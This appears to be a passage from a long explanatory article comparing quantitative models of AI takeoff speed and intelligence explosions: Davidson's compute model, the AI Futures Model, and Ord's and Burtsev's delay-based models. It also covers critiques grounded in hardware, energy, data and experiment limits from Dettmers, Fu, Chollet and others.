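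### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's simulation estimates the timing of a smooth takeoff, which starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. Because this definition is based on what AI could do rather than what companies have adopted, it avoids part of Yudkowsky's objection to using world output as a measure.

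The central quantity is effective compute, or computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. For the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. The evidence for this gap is weak, and estimates of it vary widely. OpenAI used about 300 times as much computing power to train the language model GPT-3 as it did for GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or roughly a factor of 100,000. The relation between brain size and intelligence suggested a factor of only about 100. He considered factors as low as 10 and as high as 100 million plausible.

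He first estimated how long the crossing would take without help from AI. Developers would initially increase effective compute about fivefold a year, partly by devoting a larger share of the world's AI chips to one training run. That share can't rise forever, so growth would slow to about 2.5-fold a year. At these rates the crossing would take about eight years, or 12 in a simulation with more bottlenecks.

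Automation is what makes the growth rate rise. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can put twice as much work into each of the remaining tasks, which doubles output. AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did. This helps less than it might, because the human tasks become the bottleneck. With Davidson's preferred setting for the bottleneck, even unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would add only another factor of four. His formula gives these increases in output:

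| Share of tasks automated | Minimum increase | Maximum, with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

The simulation applies the same reasoning to software research, hardware research and the wider economy. At each step it does three things:

1. It calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, and from this the share of tasks that AI can do.
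2. It adds AI's work to that of people to find the total research effort.
3. It converts this effort into better software and hardware, allowing for diminishing returns, and works out how much money is available for the next training run.

Investment also grows faster after a "wake-up" point, which Davidson sets at 6% of tasks.

The increases in the table grow without limit as the automated share approaches 100%. The full model limits them by reserving some tasks for machines and equipment or, in software research, for computing power to run experiments. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour without additional equipment would raise world output about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold.

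Automation shortens the crossing from 12 years to about five. The effect isn't larger because most of the time is spent on the early part, where AI helps only a little. For a rough estimate, suppose the automated share rises evenly across the gap from 20% to 100%, and progress speeds up by the minimum increase in the table. Progress becomes infinitely fast at the end, but the crossing still takes 40% as long as it would without automation.

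The model's best-known result, a median takeoff time of three years, comes from thousands of runs with varied inputs. The median gap in those runs is about 2,000-fold rather than 10,000-fold, because the gap can't be very large if AGI needs relatively little effective compute, and the runs exclude such impossible combinations. In many runs, AI research is also easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Takeoff takes less than 0.8 years in 10% of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another 10%.

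Davidson rules out a sudden discovery by assumption. In his model, enough computing power would have produced AGI even with the algorithms of 2020, and better algorithms only reduce the amount required. Capability also rises continuously with research effort. Something close to a jump can occur only if the gap is narrow enough for one developer to cross quickly by moving more chips into a single training run. In his personal forecast, Davidson allowed for other kinds of jump and for delays in training and deployment. He gave a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than about four months and a 10% chance of one longer than 20 years.

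### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released a simulation in December 2025 that replaces Davidson's single scale of automated tasks with two research abilities. Coding ability determines how quickly a project can run experiments. "Research taste" is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. An AI company could automate all its coding and still depend on people for judgement.

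In words, the model works as follows:

- Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments a project can run. If computing power stays fixed, additional coding labour helps less and less.
- The number of experiments multiplied by research taste gives the research effort.
- Research effort makes software more efficient, but each further improvement requires more effort than the last.
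- Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, and more effective compute improves both coding and taste.

The main inputs are how fast computing power and human labour grow, how much the need for experiments slows progress, how hard ideas are to find and how quickly AI's taste improves. To estimate when AI will automate coding, the group extrapolates time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The group relies on intuitive guesses for many other inputs.

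The model projects a path through three milestones. An "automated coder" can replace a project's entire coding staff. A "superhuman AI researcher" also matches the best human researcher's taste, and makes human researchers unnecessary. Superintelligence is better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. With settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in less than three. Lifland raised the second figure to 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model omits the automation of hardware research and the wider economy.

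The same equations apply before and after each milestone, so reaching one doesn't cause a jump. Growth can still accelerate as it does in singular models. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without more computing power. This is the model's "taste-only singularity", although growth eventually levels off at a limit of intelligence. If ideas get harder to find too quickly, the acceleration fades and further progress requires more computing power.

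A different infinity can appear in the time horizon because of the choice of measure, as in Ord's example of the average time between mistakes. The builders expect AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, and its time horizon would then be infinite. They therefore prefer a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but users can choose an exponential curve instead.

### How little smoothness implies about speed

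Growth at a constant rate can still have sudden effects, as in Yudkowsky's picture of machines passing quickly through the human range. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A rise from 5 to 15 would lead to a paper in a minor journal, but a later rise from 66 to 200 would transform society.

A smooth model with a rising growth rate can also follow the same path as a singular one for years, as the floored curve followed the halving curve. In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano described a point at which AI has doubled the speed of AI research. He suggested that the next doubling might take six months and the one after it three months. If this pattern continued indefinitely, it would lead to a singularity one year after that point. Christiano is describing smooth progress, but his path stays finite only if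 the doubling times eventually stop shrinking so fast.

The simulations have the same weakness, since assuming smooth growth leaves the timing uncertain. Every run of Davidson's model assumes that capability rises continuously, but the fastest 1% of takeoffs last less than about four months and the slowest 1% more than 28 years. The results also depend heavily on a model's structure. The AI Futures Project's earlier and new models are both smooth, but the new one puts the group's median date for full coding automation three to five years later. Most of this shift came from a new treatment of how AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and less came from new evidence about AI.

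## Theory of growth limited by elapsed time and hardware

In the singular models, every improvement in AI starts to speed up research as soon as it exists. In practice, a better training method doesn't speed up research until someone has used it to train a model, tested that model and put it to work. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) examines the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p when each cycle of training, testing and deployment takes time. He finds that strong returns then lead to a singularity only if the cycles also become shorter without limit.

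### Improvements that arrive in passes

Ord compares the loop to a microphone picking up its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough for a continuous equation to describe the growth well enough. But one pass through the AI research loop can take months or years, which is long enough for the steps to matter.

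The equation for growth in steps is:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

A(n) is capability after n passes, and f gives the gain from the next pass. However steeply f rises, A stays finite after any finite number of passes, because each pass adds a finite amount. If f is A², for example, the continuous equation has a singularity, but the stepwise version roughly doubles the number of digits in A with each pass.

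To put the passes on a calendar, Ord gives the nth pass a duration T(n), which he calls its generation time. The date at which pass n ends is then:

t(n) = T(1) + T(2) + … + T(n)

Capability on any date is the level that the last completed pass reached. He calls the combined model a time-embedded difference equation.

### The singularity theorem

In this model, capability has a singularity if and only if both of these conditions hold:

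- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- Capability grows without bound as the number of passes increases.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many passes fit in before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. If capability has an upper bound, even infinitely many passes cannot push it higher. But if the generation times have a finite total and capability has no upper bound, infinitely many passes fit into a finite period, and capability exceeds every finite value before the period ends.

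Generation times can shrink towards zero without having a finite total. If the nth generation takes 1/2^n years, the generations last six months, three months, six and a half weeks and so on, and they add up to one year. Capability becomes infinite at the end of that year, even if every generation adds the same small amount. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the generations last a year, six months, four months, three months and so on. These times also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. About 12,000 generations fit into the first ten years and about 270 million into the first 20, but the number is finite on every date.

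Solomonoff's model passes this test because its waits of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. Ord also discusses a proposal by Eth and Davidson in which AI systems keep finding ways to train their successors faster. This would also produce a singularity if it could continue without limit, but Ord expects training time to reach a minimum first.

A model must meet both conditions to have a singularity, however far it exceeds one of them. Ord gives two extreme examples. In the first, the nth pass takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2^A, where A is current capability. Starting from 1, capability has 620 digits after four passes, or just over two years, but the model has no singularity. In the second, the nth pass takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. This model reaches a singularity after about 100.6 years, but its capability is still only about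 517 at year 100. Whether a model has a singularity therefore reveals very little about when it produces large changes.

### Why larger gains cannot replace shorter passes

If every pass takes at least some minimum time, infinitely many passes would take forever, so a singularity is impossible. The table shows how a minimum changes growth under dA/dt = A², with time in years, which without a minimum reaches infinity after one year. In the stepwise versions, the gains from each month or quarter arrive all at once when it ends.

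| Years since start | Continuous | Monthly passes | Quarterly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1 | no finite value | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| 1.25 | no finite value | 55 | 7 |
| 1.5 | no finite value | 5.9 million | 19 |
| 1.75 | no finite value | 4 × 10^46 | 111 |

The quarterly version reaches 1.6 trillion after two and a half years. A minimum pass time prevents infinite growth in both cases, but with monthly passes it delays the enormous growth by only about half a year.

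The monthly version also shows why Ord wants to keep generation time separate from doubling time. In the 18th month, capability grows about 700-fold, which is a doubling every 3.2 days. In the 19th, it doubles every 1.6 days, and the doubling time keeps halving roughly every month. Each generation still takes a month, so there is no singularity. Doubling times that shrink towards zero are therefore evidence of super-exponential growth, but not of a singularity.

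A 700-fold gain in one pass would also be a very large step between one model and the next. Ord worries about such steps because they would leave society no chance to learn from the harm caused by systems of intermediate ability. A minimum pass time limits how often improvements arrive, not how large they are, so it doesn't prevent such steps.

The result doesn't depend on treating progress as a staircase. Ord also considers a smooth equation with a delay, in which growth today depends on the capability of some time ago:

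dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

With a fixed delay T, growth over the next T years depends only on capability levels AI has already reached. These are finite, so the growth is finite too, and the same argument applies to each later period.

Ord argues for a minimum pass time from the variety of loops that could improve AI, because the theorem doesn't establish that one exists. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, takes decades. Designing better pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, takes months. Redesigning the scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools and organises its work, can take seconds. But a model that only rewrites its scaffold is improving a tiny part of what makes AI good at research, and Ord expects it to run out of useful changes quickly.

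Ord concludes that generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. This is plausible, but he gives no measured minimum, and the consequences depend on how long it is. People might have time to examine each generation of systems if the minimum were a year, but if it were a day, growth could be too fast for anyone to respond to, with or without a singularity. Ord regards even a tenfold speedup as dangerous and suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

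### Growth between exponential and singular

Super-exponential growth without a singularity is also possible when improvements take effect immediately. For a continuous equation dA/dt = f(A), each small rise in capability, dA, takes dA/f(A) units of time. Adding up these times gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If f stays above zero and this integral is finite, the model has a singularity. For f = A^p, the integral is finite whenever p is above 1, so every power law with super-exponential growth also has a singularity. Models that use only power laws therefore leave out super-exponential growth without a singularity.

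The simplest case in between is dA/dt = A log A. Its percentage growth rate is log A, which rises forever, but the integral is infinite. The solution is a double exponential:

A(t) = A(0)^(e^t)

Starting from 10, capability reaches 523 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and about 10^20 after three, but it remains finite at every point in time.

Ord arrived at this equation before learning that Kurzweil had proposed it, and his reasoning is similar, with AI researchers in place of internet users. He concedes that this middle class is narrow in continuous models. Duplicated effort or increasingly difficult research could easily slow growth enough to fall below it.

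If each pass takes a minimum time, a much wider range of functions f gives super-exponential growth without a singularity. The range includes any f that rises faster than in proportion to A, even A² and e^A. Ord therefore considers such growth the default outcome of a strong feedback loop, whereas the economic models would have predicted a singularity.

### Four phases from human speed to a plateau

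If each pass multiplies capability by the same factor, a minimum pass time eventually makes growth exponential. Ord thinks this is quite plausible. He describes four phases: exponential growth at human speed, super-exponential growth while AI shortens the passes, exponential growth at machine speed once the passes reach their minimum time, and a plateau as capability nears a ceiling.

In a numerical example, the first pass takes a year, and every pass raises capability by 50%. AI makes each pass 10% shorter than the last until passes reach a minimum of one month. Without the minimum, infinitely many passes would be complete after ten years. With the minimum, the third phase begins after 24 passes and about 9.2 years, when capability has grown 17,000-fold. By year ten it has grown about 650,000-fold, and it then grows 130-fold a year until it nears the ceiling. A singular model would fit the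 second phase well but fail completely in the third.

The ceiling might be well below the greatest possible intelligence. Ord notes that even the best silicon chip or neural network might fall far short of what other designs could achieve, and that the available training data lacks much information about many subjects. Progress could also stop earlier because of limitations in the AI that started the process. He therefore warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would end with a perfectly rational or all-knowing system.

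### Why measured returns cannot settle the question

In a power-law model, the exponent p is the same at every level of capability, so one good measurement of p would be enough to determine whether there is a singularity. If f can be any function, whether there is a singularity depends on the entire curve, so Ord thinks measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

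If the nth pass has a generation time of 1/n^1.01 instead of 1/n, the 100th pass is less than 5% shorter, yet only the 1/n^1.01 case can have a singularity. Measurements of AI capability are far too noisy to detect such a difference. Even a perfect record of the first 100 passes would not show whether the 101st would reach a minimum generation time.

Ord would look at the exponent, whether it is rising or falling, and how quickly and how far generation times could shrink. These measurements can help predict the next few passes, which may be what a company or regulator most needs to know, but they don't show whether growth is heading for a singularity. Ord acknowledges that his own classification has a related weakness, because it sorts curves by their behaviour at infinity and a real process will depart from the equations before then.

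Burtsev (2026) adds in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that a benchmark trend could mislead because a loop that has just become self-amplifying may at first speed up too little for anyone to notice. Rapid progress can also come from more spending, researchers and chips, without any self-amplification.

### Capability that software reaches and hardware can run

Burtsev's model contains both a delay and a limit on hardware. Its central quantity is a reproduction number:

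R = χa/σ

Here a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. The delay limits how fast this happens, because the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most a factor of R during each delay, however much research the developers do. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, the effect can double at most once every six months.

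The capability scale runs from 0 in 2026 to 1 at the limit of the present research approach. Burtsev places AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. He uses expert surveys to set the pace without feedback, so that AGI arrives in 24 years, and fixes the delay at six months. Changing only a gives these results:

| Strength of feedback (a) | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between |
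|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

In the last case, AI goes from AGI to superintelligence in less time than one delay, so the delay doesn't guarantee a slow transition, for the same reason that Ord's minimum pass time doesn't. In every case R eventually falls below 1, because Burtsev assumes progress gets rapidly harder near the limit. A scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and start another period of self-amplification.

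These runs assume that hardware is always sufficient. To relax this, Burtsev separates the capability that software has reached from the capability that the available computing power can run. He defines headroom as the computing power available when the software reaches AGI, divided by the amount that AGI needs. He assumes headroom of 8, 2 or 0.75, available computing power that grows by about 28% a year, and a superintelligence that needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI. Applying his equations to the case with a = 3 gives the following delays:

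| Headroom at AGI | Delay to AGI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none |
| 2 | none | 3.8 years |
| 0.75 | 1.2 years | 7.7 years |

The limit matters far more when software improves faster. With a = 15 and the most generous headroom, it lengthens the transition in the same equations from less than six months to about ten years. Hardware has to grow another 12.5-fold after AGI, and software improves so quickly that there is almost no time for that growth to happen alongside it. If computing power grew 2.7-fold a year, the transition would take about two and a half years.

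These long delays depend on the hundredfold requirement staying fixed as software improves. In a software-driven explosion, better software might mainly reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Burtsev allows for such reductions in principle, but the runs with limited hardware use one fixed requirement. The assumption of a fixed requirement is weakest in the fastest scenarios, where it also affects the results most.

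Another simplification, which works in the opposite direction, is that software capability keeps rising on its original path even when no one has enough hardware to run it. In reality, software that can't be run can't contribute to research. Burtsev acknowledges that computing power could also affect the feedback itself, by shortening development cycles or making research more productive. He calls the runs conditional demonstrations, not forecasts, because no one has directly measured *a*, how *χ* rises with capability, or how quickly research gets harder.

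### Ceilings on power, data and capital

Jafari and colleagues ask when physical ceilings can rule out a singularity without help from other assumptions. They place an upper bound on the growth of capability, I:

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t)

The factor φ is the rate at which hardware can process information for learning. Usable power, data transfer and memory bandwidth each limit this rate, and the lowest limit applies. The paper calculates the power limit by taking the electricity entering a data centre, subtracting losses in conversion and cooling, and applying Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. The other factor, Φ, is how much a system at capability I gains from a given amount of processing.

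A cap on power keeps φ finite, but it rules out a singularity only if the integral of 1/Φ up to infinity is infinite, which is the same test Ord applies to f. The cap prevents a singularity if Φ is proportional to I or I log I, but not if it is proportional to I². With I², a more capable system gains so much more from each unit of processing that the model reaches a singularity even in a data centre with constant power, and halving the power only doubles the time this takes.

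The result shows that a power limit alone restricts how much computing a system does, but not how much it learns from that computing. However, infinite capability on a finite machine makes sense only if the measure of capability has no maximum. The measure that Jafari and colleagues propose has a maximum because it records how close a system's test errors are to their lowest achievable levels, and it can rise no further once the system reaches them.

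The framework also allows hardware, data and energy to grow as capability rises. Each resource adds to the total growth exponent, depending on how useful it is and how quickly it expands. For example, suppose software alone gives an exponent of 0.8 and computing power has a weight of 0.5. If computing power rises 10% for every 10% rise in capability, the total is 1.3. If chip production limits that rise to 2%, the total is 0.9, which is too low for a singularity.

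Capital alone could cause a singularity if its percentage growth rate kept rising as the stock grew. Jafari and colleagues argue that the rate can't keep rising, because lenders limit borrowing, large orders push up the prices of chips and power, and building capacity faster costs more. Under these constraints, capital grows at most exponentially.

One of the paper's examples leaves out the constraints and lets capital reach infinity at a finite date. The paper concludes that capability would stay finite if the software exponent were 1 or less, but its inequality implies the opposite, because the example assumes that the total effect of the added resources also becomes infinite by that date. Hardware that grew without limit could therefore produce a singularity even with weak returns to software.

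Landauer's principle and the accounting of power losses come from established physics, but the paper assumes the link between information processing and capability. That link depends on the maximum capability gained per bit, which the paper defines but does not measure, so its formula for the ceiling does not give a numerical value.

### Investment and the cost of building quickly

The *GATE* (2025) model, from the research organisation Epoch AI, treats the supply of hardware as an economic decision. Investment pays for the computing power that trains and runs AI. More capable AI then automates more tasks, which raises output and leaves more money to invest. The model also includes improvements in hardware and software, and adjustment costs that make rapid expansion more expensive than gradual expansion.

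Growth can still be fast despite these costs. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model surges more easily than expected and that it supports much larger investments in AI. They present these results alongside widely differing forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years, whereas others consider world growth of more than 30% a year plausible.

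GATE mainly models the approach to full automation and probably predicts poorly what happens afterwards. In the model, training is valuable mainly because it increases the share of tasks AI can do. Once AI can do them all, the computing power devoted to training falls to zero, even though systems that can do more than people might still be worth training. The model can therefore show how investment and construction costs affect the start of a takeoff, but it leaves out most of the growth beyond human level.

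## Why some theorists reject models without physical terms

The models in the previous section keep the growth equation and add terms for time and hardware. Some critics reject any takeoff model without such terms. They think an equation that derives future capability from present capability leaves out what governs progress, such as chips, electricity, experiments and the surrounding society.

A physical constraint can cap growth, slow it or delay it. Suppose computing power would otherwise double every year. If it is capped at 64 times today's amount, it doubles for six years and then stops growing. If it can double only every two years, it takes 12 years to reach that level but can keep growing. If a two-year wait for a power station delays growth, computing power reaches that level in year eight instead of year six, then keeps doubling every year.

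A limit on the final level rules out both singularities and endless exponential growth. A limit on the growth rate rules out only singularities, and a delay rules out neither. Critics often assert one kind of constraint while their opponents refute a different one.

### Dettmers on the end of hardware improvement

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods of running neural networks with less precise numbers. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) starts from the fact that a computer has to move information as well as transform it. A chip stores data in several layers of fast memory called caches, which all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their data is further from the circuits that do the arithmetic. Shrinking transistors therefore improves arithmetic much faster than it improves memory, and memory now fills almost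 all of a chip's area. Dettmers says a designer could easily fit 10^19 operations a second onto one chip, but the memory could not supply data fast enough to use them.

Dettmers thinks graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, high-bandwidth memory, and shorter numbers. Chips went from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones. Each step roughly doubles the arithmetic a chip can do, but a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more, to a single bit. He argues from his own research that the useful reductions have already been made.

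In December 2025 he said the scaling of AI models had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left. The longer estimate runs until the end of 2027.

He argues more generally that linear progress needs exponential resources, so each further improvement of the same size takes several times the resources of the last. This is partly because resources take up space and get harder to bring together, and partly because most new ideas refine old ones. He cites particle physics, where experiments costing billions have mostly ruled out theories. In AI, better GPUs used to offset the growing need for resources, but he says they no longer do. A superintelligence would face the same need, so he expects it to fill gaps in existing capabilities without extending the frontier.

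Price data suggest that hardware improvement has slowed but don't show that it has stopped. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that operations per dollar for the best AI chips rose less than tenfold over the previous decade, or less than 26% a year. The chapter estimates that a cluster with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4 would cost about a trillion dollars if operations per dollar improved by about 35% a year. Over six years, improvement of only 26% a year would raise that cost to about 1.5 trillion dollars, and no improvement would raise it to about 6 trillion. Growth would therefore become much more expensive if chips stopped improving, but when it stopped would depend on how much investors were willing to pay.

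### Better software on the same chips

Dan Fu leads the team that writes low-level chip software at Together AI, which sells AI computing services. In his reply to the hardware argument, summarised in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he says developers waste most of the capacity of the hardware they already have. Large training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Fu also notes that current models were trained on older hardware, and that clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had yet to make a difference. He expects another tenfold gain in performance from designing software and hardware together.

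This is a good reply to the claim that progress is about to stop, but it doesn't remove the limit. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would be a fivefold gain, or 2.3 doublings, and even a tenfold gain is only 3.3 doublings. As with the shorter numbers, engineers can make this gain only once. Some of it may also be out of reach, because chips are idle partly while they wait for data, the problem Dettmers describes.

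The same problem affects whole clusters, because chips that train one model together have to exchange data. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024) calculates that a training run of more than about 10^31 operations is infeasible even at low utilisation. An H100, the Nvidia GPU released in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second and draws 700 watts. A run of that size would need about 1.3 billion H100s at full speed for three months. They would draw about 900 gigawatts, more than 4% of all the energy the world uses. The limit might be much higher for models with fewer but wider layers, or for training that processes more data between updates.

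Dettmers's own research shows progress without better chips. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he describes working on a small open model that at first solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix reported bugs in real software. The model kept miscopying the names of functions. When Dettmers added a search for the closest existing name, its score rose to 7%. Making sure its commands were properly closed raised the score to 14%, and further changes brought it to 24%. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored 25% at the time.

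This result fits his claim that better methods fill gaps, because the small model caught up with a stronger one without passing it. But the same small model's score rose from nearly zero to 24% on the same type of hardware, and a takeoff model that included only chips would not have shown that change.

Fu and Dettmers also agree that AI already helps with technical work. In *The End of GPU Scaling?*, their January 2026 podcast debate, Fu says AI agents are now useful even for writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently a chip runs. Dettmers advises people to use agents or be left behind. They disagree about how much more AI will be able to help.

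The principle that linear progress needs exponential resources doesn't rule out a singularity. It already holds in Jones's growth model, where each doubling of software efficiency needs more research effort than the last. That model still has a singularity when AI does all the research and r is above 1, because research effort then grows faster than the amount each doubling requires.

The principle therefore rules out an explosion only if progress doesn't supply the resources for further progress. Better software supplies research labour, but it doesn't directly supply memory chips, factories or power stations. The strength of the feedback loop depends on whether extra labour can replace this hardware, and we can't work that out just from the resources each improvement takes.

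### Landauer's limit and the human brain

Another reply to Dettmers is that computers are still far from the limits set by physics. The best-known of these is Landauer's limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information:

E = k_B × T × ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. Before erasure, a bit could have been 0 or 1, and afterwards it has one fixed value. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to become more disordered to compensate, and the heat released by erasure makes them so. At 300 kelvin, close to room temperature, the minimum heat is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, express this limit as a maximum of about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule, far more than any present hardware achieves.

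At full speed, an H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per 16-bit operation, enough to erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's limit. But multiplying two numbers involves many logic gates, and the number of bits erased depends on the circuit. If we counted only the 16 bits of the result, the chip would use about 15 million times the minimum energy. If the circuit erased 1,000 bits along the way, it would use about 240,000 times the minimum. The chip's 700 watts also power memory and data movement, so the energy per operation covers more than arithmetic.

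Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can in principle avoid erasure by using reversible steps that keep enough information to run backwards. Takahashi and Hayashi show that a system supplied with blank memory can record information while releasing almost no heat. But preparing blank memory takes energy. When that energy is counted and the system has to reuse its memory, a limit the size of Landauer's applies again. They recommend that any comparison of systems state which energy flows it counts.

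These gaps are large by engineering standards, but exponential growth could close them fairly quickly. A factor of 240,000 is about 18 doublings, and a factor of 15 million is about 24. If energy efficiency doubled every year, conventional computers would reach the limit in roughly two decades.

The human brain gives a more practical comparison. It runs on about 20 watts, while a modern GPU uses more than 1,000 (Zhu and Zhu, 2026, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*). One gigawatt, the scale of the largest data centres, could power 50 million brains. Human-level intelligence is therefore physically possible at very low power, so an argument based on energy alone cannot show that human-level AI must use enormous amounts of energy.

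In a forum comment, Dettmers says that the brain packs computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer we will ever be able to design. He says silicon with the same density would overheat, and he doubts that anyone could manufacture it. This objection applies only to silicon brains, and doesn't rule out other materials or algorithms that need less computation than the brain. In his essay, he also argues that human brains cannot get any larger because a pregnant woman could not supply enough energy for both her own brain and the baby's. A data centre doesn't have that limit, because it can draw millions of times as much power as a body.

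How much a low-power brain matters depends on how much hardware AI needs to match it. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* disputes the view that human-level AI needs extraordinary amounts of computing power, but accepts that a scenario in which AI-run robots take over human work would not work if controlling each robot took 10,000 high-end GPUs. At 700 watts per GPU, a one-gigawatt data centre could then control only about 140 robots, compared with about 1.4 million if each robot needed one GPU.

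### Chollet on intelligence outside the brain

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, made a different objection in a 2017 essay, whose summary Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet argues that a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He says that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation, and that our environment currently limits us more than our brains do. He concludes that improving one part of the system would not cause an intelligence explosion.

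In an interview published by AI Podcast Clips, Chollet says his first objection to the explosion argument is that it relies on an unstated definition of intelligence. He expects intelligence to increase as civilisation and AI advance, but according to Mind Matters (2018), he expects the pace to be linear, like that of other scientific achievements.

Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, shows how much one bottleneck can limit a speedup. If a share s of the work can be sped up without limit and the rest stays the same, the whole job can run at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast. If thinking takes half the time needed for a discovery, infinitely fast thinking would only double the rate of discovery. The maximum is tenfold if thinking takes 90% of the time, and a hundredfold if it takes 99%. Chollet's argument therefore implies a limit on the rate of progress, but the limit depends on the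 share of the work that can be sped up, which nobody has measured for intelligence as a whole.

Amdahl's law sets a fixed maximum speedup only while the slow part of the system stays unchanged, and the best reply is that this part can improve too. Many copies of an AI can work together, as people do in a society, and they start with much of human culture because they learn from human writing. They can also design better instruments and working methods.

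Yudkowsky's comparison of chimpanzees and humans also weakens Chollet's claim, because it suggests that differences between brains can matter enormously. But people with essentially modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years without science, which supports Chollet's view that accumulated culture accounts for much of what humans can do.

Chollet also used the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats all others on average across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that this is a trivial claim about random problems. Real problems have regularities that a better method can exploit, so one mind can outperform another on every task that matters to us without contradicting the theorem.

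The prediction of linear progress also depends on the unit. If computing power doubles three times every decade, the number of doublings rises linearly while computing power rises exponentially. So linear progress in science conflicts with exponential growth in AI only if both are measured on the same scale.

### Experiments and adoption at real-world speed

Kevin Kelly's objection that slower processes would hold back fast thinking applies most clearly to experiments. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* predicts that AI will soon run into limits on computing power, algorithms, data, scientific progress and the predictability of the world, and concludes that people will have more time to adapt. This is a claim about slower progress or a delay, and it would still hold if AI eventually became far more capable than people.

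Dettmers gives the example of high-bandwidth memory, which has to be developed, manufactured, tested and integrated with other components. He thinks a superintelligence would not speed this up. His claim is too strong if intelligence can reduce the number of attempts. A new memory chip might take one year to design and four years to build and test in repeated rounds. Instant design would cut the total from five years to four. If better predictions also halved the number of rounds, the total would fall to two years. Physical work would still set a minimum time, though a much shorter one.

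Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher and forecaster, proposes measuring takeoff by this kind of physical progress. In *Not all short timelines are created equal* (Planned Obsolescence), she imagines that AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in 2028. She then asks how much progress fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year, measured in years of progress at the old human pace.

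People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would first improve its own software for some months, with little visible change in physical technology. The improved AI would then need only days to months to develop technology that would have taken people centuries. People who expect a slow takeoff think the feedback loop also needs automated factories, chip production and other physical work, so the same transformation would take years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, because they think automated research would speed up progress only modestly or just keep it from slowing down.

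The slow view includes physical terms and still predicts an unrecognisable world within years, so adding physical terms to a model doesn't make it predict modest change. The prediction depends much more on how quickly AI can take over the physical work.

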